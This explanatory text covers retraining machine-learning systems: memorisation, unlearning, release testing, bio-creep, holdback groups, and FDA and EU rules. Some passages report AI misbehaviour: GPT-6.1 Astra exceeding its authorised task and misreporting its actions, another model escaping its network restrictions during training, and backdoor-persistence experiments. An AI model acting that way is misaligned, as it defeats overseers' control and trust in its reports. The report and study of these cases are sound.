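A log can still identify people after their names are removed, and a language model can memorise the details that remain. Training lowers the loss on each stored example. For most text, the model can do this by learning grammar and common facts, but these don't help it predict a phone number. The chance of guessing ten random digits is one in 10 billion, which corresponds to a loss of 23. If the model learns to give each correct digit a probability of 90%, the chance of producing the whole number rises to 35% and the loss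 falls to about 1. The model can only reach that probability by storing the number in its parameters.

A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times, such as the signature in emails that a user repeatedly pastes into a chatbot. Removing duplicates before training therefore helps, as does filtering out strings that look like phone or account numbers. The backdoor experiments show that 250 documents can leave a lasting trace in a large model, but those documents all repeated the same pattern, whereas a private detail may appear only once. Hillel and colleagues list recovering training data among the known attacks on language models, so it isn't enough that ordinary users never see the text.

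### Why deleting the record is not enough

When a company deletes a conversation from its log, future training runs can't use it, but the current model doesn't change. The company can't simply subtract the record's effect from the model, as the spam filter from the first section shows. A genuine invoice from a stranger lowered the weight for "invoice" from 2.5 to 2.418. Suppose the next message was a similar invoice that turned out to be spam, which raised the weight to 2.439. If the owner of the first invoice asks for its deletion, adding back the 0.082 gives 2.521. But a filter trained without that invoice would have a weight of 2.518, because the first message also changed how much the second one raised the weight. After millions of further messages, the first one's influence is spread through all the later updates.

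Full retraining is the most reliable way to remove a record's influence. The company trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data, or returns to a checkpoint from before the record arrived and repeats the later training without it. A warm start from the current checkpoint isn't enough, because the record has already influenced that checkpoint's weights. If a retraining costs €800, as in the earlier advertising example, handling ten requests a day separately would cost €8,000 a day. Applying the requests together at the next scheduled run is far cheaper, and works as long as that run starts from scratch. For a large language model, even one extra run may be too expensive.

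In a training cycle, deleted data can still influence a model after full retraining. The spam provider treated its filter's undisputed verdicts as labels, so a deleted message may have influenced the labels on other people's mail. Removing that influence as well would require provenance records to find every label the old model supplied.

Approximate unlearning instead changes the existing model's parameters to approximate those of a model trained without the record. One approach estimates the record's effect mathematically, much as Ding and colleagues did for late purchases. Another trains the model to stop producing the record's text. Both can be much faster than retraining, but their results are hard to verify. A model that no longer repeats a phone number when asked directly may still complete it in another context. The ideal test compares the model with one retrained without the record,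 but this requires the retraining that approximate unlearning is meant to avoid.

Training on other data doesn't reliably erase the influence either. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then trained it for at least 1,700 more steps on clean data. The backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, however they had mixed the malicious examples into the training data. It then weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had done the mixing. This is a reason to doubt a company that claims normal updates will remove a record's influence from its model, although the experiment didn't test unlearning.

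Regulators can avoid the problem of tracing a record's influence by ordering a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Such an order takes away what the company gained from the data, which deleting the photos alone would not do. It makes sense when a company collected much of its data improperly, but it would be excessive for one user's request about one conversation. The order also has to cover later models that started from the deleted model's parameters or were trained on its output, or the company could keep most of the benefit.

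## Testing, releasing and rolling back a retrained model

After training a new version on cleaned data, a team must decide whether to release it. Tests on stored data can't show how users will react to the model, and some harms won't show up in those reactions. Careful teams therefore run several tests on each version, starting with ones that need few resources and put nobody at risk.

### Tests that no user sees

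The procedure starts with a fixed test set that the team never uses for training. The spam provider could draw 5,000 messages at random from both folders and pay people to label them. These labels don't depend on the filter's output or users' clicks, so the set can show whether a new version has learned the old version's mistakes. It still contains last spring's tax scams, so it can also show whether the new version has forgotten how to detect them. It can't show how the filter handles scams that began after the team collected the messages.

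A fixed test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose 20 candidate models are all 90% accurate and make unrelated mistakes. On 1,000 test messages, each score will typically be off by about one percentage point, and the best of the 20 will appear to be nearly 92% accurate. A team that always released the top scorer would record improvements that were not real. To address this problem in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends sequestering test data so that developers cannot access them. The agency also asks manufacturers who reuse a test set how they will stop developers from learning too much about it from repeated results.

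The team next tests the model on mail newer than its training data. If the training data end on Sunday, the team uses Monday's and Tuesday's mail. Splitting the log at random would be a weaker test, because near-identical messages from one campaign would end up in both the training and test sets. Testing on the newest mail can reveal outdated patterns and recently broken features. But the labels for this mail come from the same clicks and undisputed verdicts as the training labels, so a model that copies the old filter's errors will score well. If a new version does better on the newest mail but worse on the fixed set, either the mail has changed or the model has forgotten something. Someone has to read the messages it now gets wrong to find out which.

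Behaviour tests check for specific faults, such as flattery or invented facts, so they miss any fault that nobody thought to test for. Their value also depends on what happens after a bad result. In 2025, bad results on some of OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but these tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress.

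Subgroup tests are needed because an average can hide harm to a small group, as with the chatbot's vulnerable users. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a random test set of 1,000 would include only about 20 of them, so the team has to collect extra cases. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the model harms none of 20 independent groups, a test at the 5% significance level still has a 64% chance of flagging at least one, so it makes sense to retest any flagged group on fresh data.

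The last test before users are affected is shadow running, where the new model receives live inputs and the system logs its predictions without acting on them. This can catch crashes, slow responses, training-serving skew and a sudden jump in alerts, but it can't show how people would respond to the new model's output. A shadow chatbot can answer a user's first message, but the user's next message is a reply to the old model's answer. A shadow model on a hospital ward makes predictions about patients whom staff are treating because of the old model's alerts.

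### Releasing in stages and going back

A small A/B test gives the team its first direct evidence of how people respond to the retrained model. It gives only weak evidence about rare harm, slow changes in habits and, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, answers that people like but shouldn't.

If the test goes well, the team can release the new version in stages, for example to 5%, 25% and then 100% of users. Larger stages reveal rarer faults. If 1,000 conversations contain no harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). With 100,000 clean conversations, that limit falls to 0.003%. Each stage has to last longer than the feedback takes to arrive, or the team will widen the release before it can see any damage.

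The team keeps monitoring the model after the full release, and it should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback so that it isn't arguing about the limit while the harm continues. A rollback restores the previous checkpoint along with the feature code, thresholds and prompts used with it. This can take time. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

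Rolling back a model does not remove the effects of its mistakes from the log. If a faulty filter sent 2,000 genuine invoices to the spam folder, most of them are now in the log as undisputed spam, and the next retraining would teach the restored filter the same mistake. The team can use the model version in each log entry to find these messages, then exclude or relabel them. With warm starts, later checkpoints also inherit the fault. On a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, a fault that takes two days to notice will be in about ten checkpoints, and the team has to go back to the last checkpoint without it.

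### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and the team wants to know whether a new version raises this to 0.6%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise (80% power), with a two-sided test at the 5% significance level. If it judges one reply per conversation, the number of conversations it needs in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

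where p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.006. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The answer is about 86,000.

With 86,000 conversations in each group, the team should expect 430 harmful replies from the old version and 516 from the new one, a difference of 86. Chance typically moves this difference by about 31, so it is statistically significant only if it is larger than about 60. The observed difference will exceed 60 about four times in five.

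Smaller changes need far more data:

| Rise in harmful replies | Conversations per group |
|---|---|
| From 0.5% to 1% | 4,700 |
| From 0.5% to 0.6% | 86,000 |
| From 0.5% to 0.51% | 7.9 million |

These figures assume that someone judges every reply correctly. At a minute each, reading both groups' 172,000 conversations would take almost 2,900 hours. An automatic grader is faster, but its errors make the difference harder to detect. If it is right 92% of the time on both harmful and harmless replies, it will flag 8.42% of the old version's replies and 8.50% of the new version's, and detecting that gap takes 1.7 million conversations per group. The formula also treats conversations as independent, but people who chat several times a day tend to get similar replies, so the test needs even more conversations.

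If a team checks a running test five times and stops at the first significant result, the chance that a harmless version fails rises from 5% to 14%. Using a stricter significance level of about 1.6% at each check brings that chance back to 5%.

A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours can rarely test each one fully. To fill two groups of 86,000 conversations in that time, with 1% of traffic in each, it would need 41 million conversations a day. Most companies could detect only large faults between releases, such as a doubling of the harmful rate, and have to look for smaller ones across many releases.

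### When every release passes and the system still gets worse

Suppose the rate of harmful replies starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each checkpoint. A test against the previous checkpoint has only about a 5% chance of detecting the rise, even with 86,000 conversations per group. The rate reaches 0.6% after ten releases, or about two days, and exceeds 0.8% after a week, though nearly every release will have passed its test. If the team compared the tenth checkpoint with the version from before the decline, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with the same number of conversations.

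Statisticians call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where researchers may only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the last. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses a disease. The simulation measured sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update could pass if it was better on one measure and no more than five points worse on the other.

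In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures taking turns. After two such updates, both are 1.25 points lower. A real manufacturer might cause such a decline with good intentions, for example by using fewer inputs to make the test cheaper. In another simulation, the proposals first improved, then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the sensitivity of the last approved version under four rules:

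| What an update has to match | Steady decline | Rises and falls |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the last one allowed about nine harmful updates in the first simulation. Comparing it only with the original stopped that decline, but in the second simulation this let the software lose much of what it had gained. Comparing it with every approved version worked well in both simulations.

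That last rule also limits how often a bad update passes by chance. Each new test uses up part of its error budget, which refills as old tests drop out of a moving window. In these simulations, the rule approved at most 0.2 bad updates on average in any 15 periods.

The protection slows down good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the current version, average sensitivity over the whole run was 79.0% if the regulator approved everything, 77.1% if updates had to match the last version, and 75.3% under the strictest rule. When conditions kept changing which model was best, the rule did worse than never updating, with an average sensitivity of 68.7% compared with 71.2%. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that human experts could carry out a full review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

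In its 2024 guidance, FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. This is better than using either alone, but if sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% over several updates, it could then fall a point at a time without failing either comparison. Adding the best earlier version as a third benchmark would largely solve this problem. This is easy for a language model, because the team can keep old checkpoints and run them on the same prompts as the new one.

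### Designing a holdback group

A team can run old checkpoints on stored prompts, but this doesn't show how people's behaviour has changed over months of use. To measure that, the team needs a holdback group, which it keeps on an older version or without any model. Comparing current users with a group on an older version shows whether the updates have helped. If the group has no model, the comparison shows whether the system is useful at all, and the group's records are largely free of the system's influence.

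The team should assign people to the group at random, and by person instead of by message, because someone who switches between two chatbots carries habits from one to the other. If people influence each other, it has to assign whole units. Doctors who have learned from a model's alerts may treat their other patients differently too, so a hospital would randomise wards. This costs precision because patients on one ward tend to be alike. The number of patients has to rise by a factor of

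1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how similar they are, from 0 to 1. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs three times as many patients.

People need to stay in the group long enough for slow effects to appear, but nobody should have to use an inferior version indefinitely. A company could replace a quarter of the group every three months, so that each person stays for a year. It can also train on some of the group's outcomes, as long as it reserves the rest for evaluation.

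Withholding the model is sometimes unethical. On the invented hospital ward described earlier, early treatment cut the share of patients with the abnormal blood result who got dangerously worse from 40% to 4%. Withholding alerts for a tenth of these patients would harm three or four more people a month, for information the hospital largely has already. Randomly hiding the score from staff would deny patients the same protection.

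The hospital can still compare a new version with the current one, so every patient is covered by an alert. This shows which version works better, but little about what would happen without treatment. If a group of hospitals can't install the system everywhere at once, it can choose the order at random. The hospitals still waiting then serve as a comparison group until the last one joins, and no one has to delay the model for the study.

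Another option is to compare patients just below and just above the alert threshold. If alerts start at a predicted risk of 20%, patients at 19% and 21% are nearly the same, but only those at 21% trigger an alert. If 15% of the patients just below the threshold get worse and 5% of those just above it do, the alerts probably prevent about ten cases per 100 patients near the threshold. This comparison can't show how much the alerts help a patient with a predicted risk of 40%.

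A holdback group is easier to justify when doctors don't yet know whether a model helps. The hospital should still decide in advance what difference between the groups would end the trial, and have someone other than the model's developers check for it.

### What OpenAI has blocked

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let qualitative concerns about hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch. It had failed to announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later said that there was no such thing as a "small" launch.

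*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for use in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

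According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also showed less "model laziness", the tendency to reduce effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk of unauthorised actions. A single average score could have hidden that risk, since a large gain in finished tasks can outweigh a small rise in unauthorised actions. Setting a separate limit for each serious fault prevents this.

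The decision shows that OpenAI is willing to stop a major release, but it is a weak test of the 2025 promise because this model's metrics were bad. The difficult case in 2025 was a model that had good metrics but made testers uneasy. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The newspaper adds that the original report didn't name the evaluations, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how far the model fell short.

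A release gate may also come too late for models that can use tools. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. Teams that train such agents need rules for stopping a training run as well as for blocking a release.

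### The FDA's change control plan

FDA used to approve only "locked" medical algorithms, and manufacturers had to submit any significant change for a new review. Under a law passed in December 2022, FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The current guidance dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review, and replaces the December 2024 version. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) still divides a plan into three parts: the planned modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

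One of the examples in the 2024 version is software for intensive care that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. FDA leaves the figures blank, so the numbers here are invented:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain on more signals of the same kind. False alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity must stay within 2 points of the original. One manual update a year, identical for all hospitals. |
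| Modification protocol | How the company will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test it on sequestered cases, and update the devices and their labelling. Any update that fails stays unreleased. |
| Impact assessment | Staff may respond faster if fewer alarms are false. The model may miss more emergencies, perhaps mainly in one group of patients, so the protocol tests each group separately. |

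Suppose the original software catches 900 of 1,000 sequestered emergencies. The first update misses 25 of those 900 but catches 20 that the original missed, for a total of 895. The change is −0.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +0.8. The whole interval is above −2, so the update passes if false alarms have also fallen.

A year later, a second update catches 886. Against the first update, the interval for the change in sensitivity could run from −1.9 to +0.1 points, which would pass. Against the original device, sensitivity falls by 1.4 points, and the interval for the change could run from −2.7 to −0.1. The update fails because the plan measures sensitivity against the original device.

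The labels need as much care as the statistics. As on the hospital ward, successful treatment can hide the risk, so labeling by outcome can mark a useful alarm as false. Feng and colleagues note the same problem with a blood test for cancer, whose results change what patients and doctors do. In the protocol, the manufacturer could instead have clinicians judge the signals recorded before treatment, without telling them whether the alarm sounded.

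FDA's example also includes a change that the plan does not cover. The retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs to submit a new application because the plan contained no method for testing such predictions. Departing from an approved plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, which prohibits its sale.

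A plan can include automatic updates, which FDA says it will consider. FDA suggests that manufacturers set limits on these updates and asks whether there will be criteria for restoring an earlier version. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) report in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the current text covers labelling and quality-system duties and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

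US law also limits bio-creep between products. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. But once FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, manufacturers can use that version for the comparison, so a slow decline over several generations of devices remains possible.

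### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU AI Act cover the same step for high-risk systems, such as those that score people's credit or screen job applicants. Article 15 requires companies whose high-risk systems keep learning after release to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take measures against any feedback loops that remain. One example is the lender that rejected all self-employed applicants and so never got evidence that it was wrong. The article sets no numerical limit.

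Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the company determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. A lender could therefore document at that assessment a plan to retrain monthly on the same features, with fixed tests and limits. The exemption would not cover later adding applicants' social media posts as an input.

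The exemption resembles the FDA's plan, but with less outside control. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before approving it, while the EU lets companies assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, including credit scoring. Its scope is also less clear than that of the FDA's guidance, which explicitly covers both automatic updates and versions that people retrain and install. The Act's phrase "continue to learn" clearly covers automatic updates, but it is debatable whether it covers a model that stays frozen between monthly releases.

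Neither article applies to these companies yet. Their duties for uses such as credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.
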